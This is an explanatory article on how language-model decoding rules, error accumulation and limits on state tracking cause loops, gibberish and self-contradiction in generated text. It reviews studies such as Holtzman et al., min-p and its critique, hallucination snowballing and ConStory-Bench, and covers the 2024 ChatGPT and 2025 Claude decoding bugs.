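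Beam search looks further ahead. It keeps the b most probable partial texts, extends each with every possible token, and then keeps the b results with the highest summed log probabilities. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) explain in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* that beam search only approximates a search for the single most probable text, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length.

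Pure sampling draws each token at random with exactly the probability the model gave it. Three common adjustments change the odds before the draw. The first is temperature, a number t that divides every score before the softmax:

p(i) = exp(zᵢ/t) / (exp(z₁/t) + … + exp(z_V/t))

A temperature below 1 favors tokens that were already probable, and one above 1 evens out the odds. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens and drops the rest. Top-p sampling, also known as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Both then rescale what is left:

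p′(i) = p(i) / Z if token i is kept, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability of the kept tokens.

The toy shipwreck example shows what these rules can and can't do. *Fire* was the most probable of the three words with the original weights and the least probable with three times the weight on possibility. The table gives the probability that *fire* is the next word.

| Decoding rule | *fire*, original weights | *fire*, tripled weight |
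|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| Pure sampling | 55% | 6% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 71% | 0.6% |
| Temperature 2 | 44% | 15% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 62% | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 55% | 0% |

Cautious decoding removes an impossible word if the model already ranks it low, but if the model ranks the word first, it leaves the word's probability unchanged or raises it.

### Loops and gibberish

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) compared these methods on GPT-2 Large, which has about half as many parameters as the biggest GPT-2. They gave the model the openings of web pages it had not seen in training and analyzed 5,000 generated passages of up to 200 tokens. They used the same model to measure the perplexity of these passages and of human-written text, and counted the passages that ended in a loop, meaning a phrase repeated at least three times.

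| Source of the text | Perplexity | Ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| People | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam search, b = 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Pure sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Temperature 0.9 | 10.25 | 0.66% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 40, with temperature 0.7 | 3.48 | 8.86% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

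Greedy decoding and beam search produced text far more predictable than human writing. Given the prompt about the English-speaking unicorns, beam search repeated the name of the National Autonomous University of Mexico over and over. Pure sampling produced text that was too unpredictable. In its output, the unicorns were "Bolivian Cavalleros" who said "Lunch, marge", and a story about stranded whales included an invented creature called the "umidauda".

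Holtzman and colleagues argue that the best procedure produces text with about the same perplexity as human text, and top-p sampling came closest. They say beam search fails because people follow Grice's rule against stating the obvious, and so regularly choose something other than the most predictable word. Wiher and colleagues found that beam search does remarkably well in translation, where the source sentence leaves little freedom, but badly in story writing.

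Matching the perplexity of human writing is a fairly weak guarantee that a text makes sense, because perplexity is an average. A text that alternates between dull and bizarre passages could have the same perplexity as a good newspaper article. The top-p continuation of the whale story confused whales with birds, and another sampled continuation put fin whales in "the belly of one killer whale", although killer whales are much smaller than fin whales. Holtzman and colleagues also asked people to judge how typical the passages were, then combined their ratings with the model's probabilities in a single score. Top-p sampling scored 0.97, top-k with k = 640 scored 0.94 and pure sampling scored 0.67. However, the score is nearly zero for any method that rules tokens out completely, so they mixed a tenth of the full distribution back in for this test, which means the top-p text that people rated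 differed slightly from what top-p sampling normally produces.

### The unreliable tail

Holtzman and colleagues blame the gibberish on an "unreliable tail" of tens of thousands of tokens that each have a low probability but together get more probability than they should. Suppose that 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary would make no sense at some point in a text, and that the model gives each of them a probability of four in ten million. Nobody would notice an error in any one of those figures, but they add up to a 2% probability that the next token makes no sense.

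Training removes this probability very slowly, because its corrections to such small values are tiny.

If the tail holds 2% of the probability at every step, the chance of avoiding it for n steps is 0.98ⁿ. A text of 200 tokens would then have a 1.8% chance of containing no bad tokens, and the average text would contain four. Cutting the tail's share to 0.1% would raise the chance of a clean text to 82%, and 0.01% would raise it to 98%. The 2% is invented, and in real text the share varies from step to step, but the example shows how a model that gives almost all its probability to good tokens can still write gibberish under pure sampling.

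Top-k sampling removes the tail crudely because it keeps the same number of candidates in every context. After "The wreck lay at the bottom of the", only a few words are sensible, so a list of 40 includes many bad ones, and rescaling slightly increases their probability. After "She opened the box and found a", hundreds of nouns would do, and a list of 40 excludes most of them. Top-p sampling adapts the number of candidates to the context, and Holtzman and colleagues report that this number usually ranges from one token to a thousand.

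The tail does not account for all of GPT-2's nonsense. Radford and colleagues generated most of their printed samples with k = 40, so the "four" in "four-horned" must have been among the 40 most probable tokens when the model wrote about its unicorns. Trimming the other 50,217 would not have prevented it.

### Why a cut-off works

For several years, researchers cut off the tail mainly because doing so improved the text. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) proved a result that explains why this can work.

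Their argument starts with a limit on how far the model underestimates probabilities. Suppose the model gives every token at least 98% of its true probability. After "I went to the", the token *ate* has a true probability of zero. The other tokens' true probabilities add up to 1, so the model must give them at least 0.98 in total, which leaves at most 0.02 for *ate*. A decoder that discards every token with a probability of 0.02 or less will therefore never write *ate* there, or any other token whose true probability is zero.

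In general, if the model's log probabilities are never too low by more than δ, its probabilities are never too high by more than

1 − exp(−δ)

and any threshold at or above this value is safe. The price is that the decoder also discards real but rare continuations.

The guarantee is hard to use in practice. If the model gives some tokens only half their true probability, the safe threshold rises to 50%, which is close to greedy decoding. A threshold of 0.1% is safe only if the model never underestimates a token by more than about a thousandth of its true probability, and it is hard to believe any model is that accurate. So the theorem explains the principle well but does not justify any particular threshold.

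Finlayson and colleagues use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in for the "true" probabilities, so a true probability of zero means that people never write the token at that point in a text. People do write about fires under water, in fiction and by mistake, so even a perfect cut-off would leave such sentences in.

One source of the excess probability is the shape of the network. The largest GPT-2 computes its 50,257 scores from a list of 1,600 numbers, so it can't set every score independently, and raising one token's score also raises some others. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck. Finlayson and colleagues used it to design a decoder that keeps a token only if, given the model's output and assuming the model is well trained, the token's true probability must be above zero. It can drop an implausible token and keep a less probable but sensible one, which no threshold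 can do. In a pilot study, it beat threshold methods when all were set close to greedy decoding.

### Min-p and the 2025 dispute

Other rules set the threshold differently. Epsilon sampling uses a fixed one, and eta sampling varies it with how evenly the model has spread its probability. Min-p sampling, which Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes it a fraction of the top token's probability:

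keep token i if p(i) ≥ m × p(top token)

With m = 0.1, the cut-off is 9% when the most likely word has a probability of 90%, and 0.5% when that probability is only 5%. Like top-p sampling, this method keeps few words when one is obvious and more when many would fit.

Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p produced better and more varied text than other methods, especially at high temperatures. Their paper earned an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, a leading machine learning conference. Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) then re-examined the paper's data in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* and disputed all of its main evidence.

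They found that the paper had left out a third of its human raters' scores, those for pure sampling with temperature. With these included, they ran 12 tests of whether min-p beat another method on quality or diversity. Min-p was significantly better in five tests at the usual 5% level, but in only one after correction for the number of tests. They also tested nine model families and sizes, in base and post-trained versions, on school mathematics problems at 31 temperatures. When each method had the same number of settings to choose from, min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others.

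Nguyen and colleagues added the missing scores to their paper and ran a new human study. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p beat the other methods in that study only under conditions where every method performed below its best.

The one comparison that survived tested min-p against sampling with no cut-off at a temperature of 3, where the tail is enormous. It is good evidence for using some cut-off when the temperature is very high, but little evidence on whether min-p is a better cut-off than top-p.

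### How a mistake becomes context

Suppose the decoder picks *fire* in the story of the wreck. It then predicts the next word from a text in which something is burning on the seabed. The words that usually follow *fire*, such as *spread*, *smoke* and *flames*, all fit that text, so a few steps later the crew may be fighting the blaze after only one unlikely draw. A decoder that only appends tokens cannot delete the slip, as a human writer who noticed it would.

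Loops grow the same way. Holtzman and colleagues found that the probability GPT-2 gave to a phrase rose with every repetition. This held for most of the phrases they tried, even randomly chosen ones. Pure sampling has a similar problem. Improbable tokens build up a context unlike anything in the training text, which makes the model's next predictions worse.

In training, a base model predicts each token from text that people wrote, but in use it predicts from text it has written itself. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. If the model's own text differs slightly from what people write, it is working from unfamiliar material, and one might expect it to drift further with every step.

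He, Zhang and colleagues tested this expectation in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (2019). They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue four kinds of opening: real text, text the model had generated, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. If errors accumulated, the model's continuations should have been much better after real text than after its own, and the gap should have grown as the openings got longer.

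Tianxing He and colleagues found that a model wrote about equally well after its own openings and after real ones, even when the openings were longer. They divided the quality score after real openings by the score after the model's own, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human text, the ratio was 0.998 for 20-token openings and 1.001 for 60-token openings. Shuffled openings did some harm, with ratios rising from 1.06 to 1.10. The team concluded that models have a "self-recovery ability", and titled the published 2021 version of the paper *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*.

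After a string of random words, the model recovered the style of newspaper prose but reported that a politician had died of "mild cancer of the left foot". BLEU rewards the sentence's fluency and style, and He and colleagues note that this ratio does not measure whether a continuation is consistent with its opening. A second measure took the opening into account but covered only the next word. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the language stays fluent as a text gets longer, but much weaker evidence about whether the text makes sense.

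Arora, El Asri and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*. They treated text generation as imitation learning, where a learner who departs from the teacher's example ends up in situations the teacher never demonstrated. They found that errors do accumulate during generation and make the text worse, and that perplexity does not measure this decline.

### Defending a wrong answer

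Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) showed clearly in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* that a model's own words can lead it into error. They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4, both now obsolete, 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, such as whether a number is prime. The models nearly always wrote "Yes" or "No" before working through any of the steps, and then justified that answer.

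GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that it equals 13 × 745. This is impossible, because 13 × 745 ends in 5 and 9677 ends in 7. When the researchers asked GPT-4 in a new conversation whether 13 is a factor of 9677, it correctly answered no. Across all three sets of questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

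The right answer to these follow-up questions was "No", so a model that generally tended to answer "No" would have scored well on them. This tendency might explain part of the result for prime numbers, but it can't explain the results for the other two sets, on US senators and airline routes, where the original mistake was to answer "Yes".

Zhang and colleagues used greedy decoding, and raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference. They did not expect top-k or top-p sampling to help, because these methods narrow the choice of tokens and so can only make the model more likely to commit to an answer at once. Telling the models to think step by step sharply reduced the number of wrong answers, but the remaining wrong answers usually contained the same sort of false step that the model could recognize elsewhere.

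### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, turned the worry about drift into a general argument against models that write one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of reasonable ones, the chance that an answer of n tokens is still good is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With e at 1%, the chance of having made no error falls to 37% after 100 tokens. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, gives the half-life as about ln 2 / e, which is 70 tokens at an error rate of 1% and 700 at 0.1%. LeCun himself called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption" in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He still repeated his conclusion in September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU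 seminar*.

LeCun uses the same algebra as the calculation for the unreliable tail, but he makes a much stronger claim. The tail calculation gives the chance that a text contains no bad token. LeCun adds that one bad token ruins the whole answer. According to Miranda, his argument assumes that the error rate is the same at every position, that errors are independent, and that nothing repairs them.

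Dropping the last assumption changes the picture completely. Suppose a text goes off track with probability e at each step and, once off, returns with probability r. The chance that it is on track after n steps is

r/(e + r) + (e/(e + r)) × (1 − e − r)ⁿ

With e at 1% and r at 10%, this settles at 91% however long the text gets, while the original formula gives 13% after 200 tokens. Miranda proposes testing which kind of model better fits real systems, particularly those with a checker that rejects bad steps, but reports no results. Recovery also only partly helps the reader, because a story that gets back on track after a paragraph about a fire on the seabed still contains that paragraph.

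Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption that all tokens are alike. They argue that only a few key tokens, such as names, factual claims and changes of topic, decide whether a text holds together, and that the model almost never gets the others wrong:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where k is the number of key tokens. If a text of 1,000 tokens depends on 20 key ones, each with an error rate of 1%, and the rest are safe, it has an 82% chance of being right. Under the uniform formula it would have a chance of about 1 in 23,000.

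Arbuzov and colleagues' main cited measurement conflicts with their supposition that k grows more slowly than the text, or even stops growing. The measurement is that about 9% of tokens depend heavily on distant context, and a fixed share grows as fast as the text. At 9%, a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens and a 40% chance of being right, and one of 10,000 tokens has almost no chance. The decay is slower but still exponential. They acknowledge that their formula synthesizes other people's findings and that nobody has fitted it to data. Still, they seem right that after a bad key token, later tokens are consistent with the error and the result is fluent.

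### Models that read their own mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, draw a hopeful conclusion from the same formula. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish with a success rate of s is

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A model with 99% accuracy per step has a success rate of one half on a task of 69 steps, and a model with 99.9% accuracy has the same success rate on a task of 693 steps. So a small gain in accuracy per step can make a model useful for tasks ten times as long.

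They then measured whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each of several common five-letter words. At every turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and nearly all the models got the first step right. Without room to write out reasoning, however, the chance of a flawless run fell below 50% within 15 turns, even for Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, the best of the first group tested.

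Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. A long context alone could cause this, so Sinha and colleagues rewrote the model's earlier answers to control how many were wrong. The more errors they planted, the worse the model did at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at that turn when the earlier answers were all correct, but planted errors made them worse too. Larger models are better at continuing the pattern in their context, and here that pattern included mistakes.

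So errors were not independent, and here the dependence made things worse than (1 − e)ⁿ would predict. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that, on repetitive tasks, errors pile up faster than independence allows, usually somewhere between 10 and 300 items. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for this kind of feedback. If the error rate starts at q and each earlier error adds to it in proportion to a number c, the rate at step t is about

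q × (1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹

If q were 0.1% and c were 0.01, the error rate at step 200 would be seven times the starting rate. These values are only an illustration, and the paper does not fit the formula to data.

Versions of Qwen3 that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason before answering escaped the effect, and were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because training on rewards may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern is in the context, and because these models worked out each turn without referring to their previous answers. Asking the other models to check their own work did not fully solve the problem. In a test of how many additions a model could do in one go, DeepSeek-V3 managed no more than six without written reasoning, while GPT-5 with reasoning managed 2,176.

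These reasoning models still write one token at a time, which counts against the strongest version of LeCun's argument. However, adding numbers is very different from telling a story. Each paragraph of a story depends on the earlier ones, so a model that didn't use what it had already written would avoid copying its mistakes but would contradict itself.

Much newer models still struggle with length on harder tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), models write code for three-dimensional scenes in which one physical event has to cause the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra's score at 13 steps was about a fifth of its score on short sequences, and Fable 5.1's score fell about as much when it worked through Anthropic's coding tool. GPT-6 Astra's score fell considerably less when it worked through OpenAI's coding tool. The cause can't be determined from the drop alone, because scores would fall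 with length even if errors were independent and equally likely at every step.

### Two faults in deployed chatbots

In all these cases, the decoder did what its designers intended. Two faults in commercial systems show what happens when it does not.

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to answer ordinary questions with incoherent text. Popular Science's *ChatGPT has been generating bizarre nonsense (more than usual)* (2024) reprinted a reply that offered to "grasp-turn-tooth over a mind-ocean jello type". OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces the fault to an update meant to improve the user experience. Tokens are stored as numbers, and the bug was in the step that chooses them. On certain configurations of graphics chips, the programs that run the model returned incorrect results, so the system chose slightly wrong numbers and therefore wrong words.

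OpenAI identified the problem within minutes of opening its investigation and declared the service normal again about seven and a half hours later. Nobody can retrain a large model in that time, so the model was almost certainly sound. Every wrong token became part of the context for the next one, which may have made the output stranger, but OpenAI did not address this in its short account.

The second case is better documented. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models had got worse, and the company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* identified three overlapping bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers, and the other two affected the choice of tokens.

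The first of these began on 25 August, when a faulty configuration on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some users who asked a question in English saw a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and others got code with obvious syntax errors. The fault affected Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for about three days and Sonnet 4 for about eight.

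The other bug had a longer history. Claude's decoder uses top-p sampling, typically with p at 0.99 or 0.999, which Anthropic says is meant to avoid nonsensical output. This requires sorting the probabilities, which are spread over many chips. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most probable token sometimes vanished from the list. Some parts of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so different parts could rank different tokens first. The engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 after fixing what they took to be the cause. Removing it exposed a second fault. A shortcut for finding the top tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results, depending on factors such as how many requests the system was processing together.

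Losing the top token does the most harm when the model gave it a very high probability. Suppose the model gives the right word a probability of 98% and spreads the other 2% over poor alternatives. If the right word is lost and the decoder rescales the rest, each poor alternative becomes 50 times as probable, and the decoder is certain to pick one of them.

Anthropic switched to an exact method of finding the top tokens and accepted a small loss of speed. Its tests had missed the degradation, partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". That is a company's remark about its own product, but it fits the evidence for self-recovery, and it means a model's ability to recover can hide a broken decoder. The company has since added a check for unexpected characters, which will catch Thai script in an English answer but would miss an ordinary English word in the wrong place,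 such as *fire*.

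## How long texts come to contradict themselves

A story can include a fire on the seabed even if the decoder works as designed, because the sentence that set the scene there may be thousands of words back. As a text grows, each new sentence must be consistent with more earlier statements.

A novelist has to remember where the characters are, what each of them knows and owns, what has already happened and which rules hold in the story's world. Much of this changes during the story, as when a character leaves a room, so the writer needs the latest facts. Researchers call this state tracking, or entity tracking when it concerns particular people and things. The running total in the experiment by Sinha and colleagues was a very simple case, with a single number to track.

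### How a transformer refers back

Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of network that keeps no separate record of the story. It has only the text so far and the activations it computed for each token, and it draws on them through an operation called attention. In each layer, the network turns every token's activations into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the newest token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and converts the results into weights with a softmax:

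weight(j) = exp(q · kⱼ / √d) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √d)

Here q is the query, kⱼ is the key of token j, and d is the length of each list. The network then multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. Each layer does this many times in parallel, so it can pick out several kinds of information at once.

In a model that writes from left to right, a token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, and they never change afterwards. If a lamp is lit in chapter one and blown out in chapter three, the activations for the word *lit* stay the same. Whenever later text depends on the lamp, the model has to retrieve both passages and determine which still holds, or use a later token whose activations already combine them.

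### A campfire 3,000 words later

Suppose a story opens with "The village stood on the seabed, forty metres down" and then never mentions water again. Some 3,000 words later it is night, the travellers are cold, and the text reads "They pitched their tents and sat down around the". The model should now give *campfire* a very low probability. It can fail to do so at several points:

1. **The opening may be out of reach.** A model can attend only to tokens inside its context window, and 3,000 English words come to roughly 4,000 tokens. GPT-2's window held 1,024, so the seabed would have been gone. The windows of current models can hold whole novels.
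2. **Attention may miss it.** Suppose *seabed* gets a score of 5 and every other token gets 0. Among 200 other tokens, *seabed* receives 43% of the weight, but among 4,000 it receives less than 4%. Its score would have to rise to 8 to make up the difference. Trained networks can produce scores that sharp, but here the nearby words about tents and cold are competing for the same attention.
3. **The model may not draw the conclusion.** The opening does not mention fire. The network has to get from the seabed to water, and from water to the absence of campfires, before its last layer.
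4. **The conclusion may carry too little weight.** *Campfire* fits tents, cold and night extremely well, much as *fire* fitted the shipwreck in the toy example.
5. **The decoder may pick the word anyway.** If *campfire* keeps a probability of 2%, sampling will choose it one time in fifty.

Mitch Gordon, who worked at a company that used language models to write fiction, described the fourth failure in a 2022 blog post. He gave the now-obsolete GPT-3 a story in which the narrator said that his friend Sally had no arms, then met one friend after another who waved hello. When the narrator met Sally, GPT-3 gave *waved* a probability of 35% and wrote that she waved too. Gordon attributes the error to the model giving more weight to what is true in the "average world" than to what was true in the story. He also points out that a story needs some improbable words because they add new information.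 A decoder that uses only probabilities can't distinguish these words from ones that contradict the earlier text.

### Directions without a map

MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) describes how Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model that nearly always gives the right next step also has an accurate picture of the situation. They used street navigation in New York and the board game Othello, where researchers know the true state at every step. Their first measure checks whether the model predicts the same possible next steps after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. The second checks whether it distinguishes between sequences that lead to different positions.

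The transformers gave near-perfect directions and almost always made legal Othello moves. Yet only one of them represented Othello coherently, and none represented the city coherently. The street maps the researchers recovered from the models contained hundreds of nonexistent streets, including flyovers above other streets. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, accuracy fell from nearly 100% to 67%. How bad that is depends on route length. A 40-block route has a 33% chance of including at least one closed street, so a model that failed at every detour would score about 67% on such routes.

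Moving a camping scene to the seabed is a detour of this sort. A model can write the scene in a forest from habit, and it will be coherent whether or not the model has kept track of where the camp is. These transformers were trained on routes and games, though, and a model trained on prose may learn more about states. Gordon cites research by Jacob Andreas's group at MIT as good evidence that language models represent the world a text describes, at least roughly. He thinks these representations and simple habits probably both contribute to every token.

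Older experiments on text found a similar gap between how well models predict the next word and how well they reproduce the larger structure. *Model Criticism for Long-Form Text Generation* (Deng, Kuleshov and Rush, 2022) trained a transformer on artificial sequences in which a chain of hidden states produced the tokens. The model's perplexity on tokens was 2.28, close to the best possible 1.99. The same kind of measure, applied to the order of the hidden states, gave 64.8 for the text the model generated and 44.3 for real sequences.

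Deng and colleagues also trained GPT-2 further on Wikipedia articles. Word perplexity fell from 15.8 in the smallest version to 12.0 in the largest, but the perplexity of the section order stayed at about 5.5, compared with 4.8 for real articles. The models often wrote the same type of section twice. Transformers in these experiments stayed on topic well but were worse at structure and at tracking which words referred to the same person or thing. Deng and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models referred to things that did not exist in the text. For example, a story might say that nobody had lit a fire and then describe its glow.

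### ConStory-Bench

*Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, March 2026) measured how often models contradict themselves in full-length stories. Its benchmark, ConStory-Bench, has 2,000 prompts, most of which ask for 8,000 to 10,000 words. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the prompts from stories in seven public collections. Of these prompts, 751 ask the model to write a story from a minimal set-up, 432 to continue an opening, 422 to expand an outline, and 395 to fill in the middle between a given beginning and end.

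The benchmark sorts errors into five categories with 19 subtypes:

| Category | Subtypes |
|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | dates, durations, being in two places at once, effects without causes, faulty causal logic, abandoned plot elements |
| Characterization | memory, knowledge, changes in skill, forgotten abilities |
| World-building | core rules, social norms, geography |
| Factual detail | appearance, names, quantities |
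| Narrative style | point of view, tone, style |

The campfire would be a violation of core rules, which include natural laws that a story breaks without explanation.

An automatic checker finds the errors in four stages, using the language model o4-mini as what researchers call a model judge. First, the model reads the story with separate instructions for each category and extracts suspicious passages. It then compares the passages in pairs and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. For each contradiction, it records both quotations and its reasoning. Finally, it produces a report that gives the position of every quotation.

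The score is the number of errors per 10,000 words, calculated for each story and then averaged. All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average story length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 0.113 | 9,050 words |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.520 | 8,929 words |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.537 | 6,237 words |
| GPT-4o | 0.711 | 1,241 words |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.447 | 1,442 words |
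| LongAlign 13B | 3.664 | 1,624 words |

GPT-5's score equals one detected error in about 88,000 words, the length of a novel, or one in every eleven of its stories. The highest scores are partly due to short fragments, which raise the average because a single error in 500 words scores 20. LongAlign made 0.20 errors per story, and dividing its total errors by its total words would give only about 1.2 per 10,000.

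Most models made the most errors in factual details and timelines. Most also did worst when they had to invent a story from a minimal set-up. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, scored 0.67 on that task and 0.50 or less on the other three (higher is worse).

### What the checker misses

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had another model write 200 stories with 1,000 deliberate inconsistencies. The checker found 550 of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were real. It found only 35% of the style errors, but 57% to 63% of the errors in each other category. Two professional web novelists found about 14% on average. But they earned a dollar per story and got through all 200 in two days, so their results are weak evidence of how careful readers would compare.

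If the checker performed equally well on GPT-5's stories, the true rate would be about 0.18 errors per 10,000 words, or one in 55,000 words. Natural errors may well be harder to spot than planted ones, which would make the true rate higher. Correcting for how the benchmark counts errors would also raise the estimate. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (Wan and Chen, 2026) reports that the benchmark's released code counts how many subtypes of error a story contains, so three characters whose eyes change color count as one error.

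The checker also raises false alarms, and some of the five sample errors printed in *Lost in Stories* look like false alarms. One sample is a clear contradiction, in which a man has blue eyes and later has emerald eyes that match his twin's. But in another, the narrator has been hitchhiking since the age of 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned", and later says that it has been about six years. Both statements are true if the story takes place around 1996, but the checker treated the first as a claim to ten years on the road. In a third, the narrator lives under a ruined opera house and describes a night when it was full of life, which is probably a flashback.

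### Length, position and uncertainty

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to length. The correlation between the two was 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If any two facts in a story had the same small chance of conflicting, a story twice as long would contain about four times as many errors, because it has about four times as many pairs of facts. The slower growth they found suggests that models do better than this, but a checker that misses more errors in longer texts would also make the growth look slower.

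The paper places most contradictions in the middle of the story, between 40% and 60% of the way through, but its averages are somewhat earlier. For six of the seven subtypes it reports, the original fact appears on average between 20% and 24% of the way through, and the contradiction between 34% and 49%. An average near the middle is weak evidence that contradictions cluster there. If the two passages were placed at random, the later one would on average be two-thirds of the way through, so these contradictions come earlier than expected by chance. This may be because models establish most of their facts early, or because the checker is less thorough towards the end.

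The distance between the two conflicting passages averages 31% of the story for contradictions about geography, but only 5% for confusions of point of view. In a 9,000-word story, 31% is about 2,800 words, close to the gap in the campfire example. Avoiding contradictions about geography requires better access to distant text, while checking neighbouring paragraphs could catch most confusions of point of view.

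Errors also coincide with uncertainty. Li and colleagues measured entropy, which is the surprisal a model should expect on average from its next token:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

In passages with errors, entropy was 19% higher than in the whole text for a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters and 12% higher for one with 30 billion. High entropy has been proposed as a warning signal that triggers a check. The difference is small for that purpose, and the comparison is weak because many of the errors concern names, dates and quantities, which are hard to predict even when they are right, whereas the whole text contains many easily predicted words such as *the*. A comparison with correct names and dates would show whether the errors themselves raise entropy.

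### Newer models, different checkers

In *ConWriter*, Li, Yang and colleagues (August 2026) ran the o4-mini checker on stories of at least 12,000 words from newer models. GPT-5.4 nano scored 0.08, GPT-5 0.20, Qwen3.5-Plus 0.33 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.66. They used only 20 prompts, so the scores for GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5 come from about two and five errors respectively, too few to rank the models.

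A month later, Wan and Chen used 100 of the prompts with a newer judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and revised instructions. Under the benchmark's counting method, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 6.2 on stories of about 10,000 words, more than nine times its score in *ConWriter*. When they counted every reported contradiction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 9.3 and GPT-5.6 Luna scored 8.0.

The writing model was the same in both studies, so most of the difference probably comes from the checking. Wan and Chen's prompts were also all of the harder, open-ended type, but prompt type made a much smaller difference in the original benchmark. In a sample of 20 stories that they checked by hand, one change to the judge's instructions nearly tripled the number of alerts, and about the same share of them were correct. The original checker may therefore have missed many errors, so GPT-5's figure of one error in 88,000 words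 is best used to rank it against other models under the same checker. But when Wan and Chen inserted 24 pairs of statements that agreed with each other, the newer judge wrongly reported six of the pairs as contradictions.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Stories Evolve*, used a stricter definition on interactive stories, in which a player's choices shape each step. A step counts as a contradiction only if three conditions hold:

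- The earlier text states a fact or unavoidably implies it.
- The new text conflicts with that fact about the same thing at the same time.
- Nothing in the new text explains the change.

The campfire might fall outside this definition, because a seabed in a story does not necessarily rule out fire, and Chen and colleagues exclude what is merely implausible. They tested 12 models, ranging from Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters to GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Larger models kept a story going for more steps but were not reliably better at avoiding contradictions.

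### Keeping a record outside the network

If a transformer has no separate record of the story, a program around it can keep one. Usually this is a running summary, which the model rewrites after each chapter and reads before writing the next. Wan and Chen compared this with a structured record that has separate entries for characters, past events and unresolved plot threads. The model updates individual entries and can also search earlier chapters.

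They tested both methods on stories of up to 100,000 words. A judge that reads a whole story that long reports too few errors. In an early trial, reported contradictions rose only from 3.7 to 9.3 per story while length rose fivefold. They therefore had the judge look for contradictions mainly in the last 10,000 words or so, using the earlier text as evidence.

| Model and method | Contradictions per 10,000 words, short stories (10,000 words) | Long stories (100,000 words) |
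|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, summary | 9.2 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, structured record | 6.4 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, summary | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, structured record | 6.8 | 7.2 |

In one of GPT-5.6 Luna's stories, a videotape implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so birth dates matter to the plot. Dr. Vale says in an early chapter that she was born in 1961. The running summary later gave her birth year as "approximately 1963", and near the end of the story her birth date is 6 February 1963. Each rewrite of the summary could change a fact, and the next chapter had no other source for it. With the structured record, her birth year stayed the same once she had stated it.

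A record preserves mistakes equally well. In a horror story by the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, Bishop Armitage orders an exorcism in the opening chapter, but a few chapters later he is called Bishop Haldane. The model copied the new name into the record and used it from then on. It could have searched the opening chapter for the old name, but it hardly ever ran searches.

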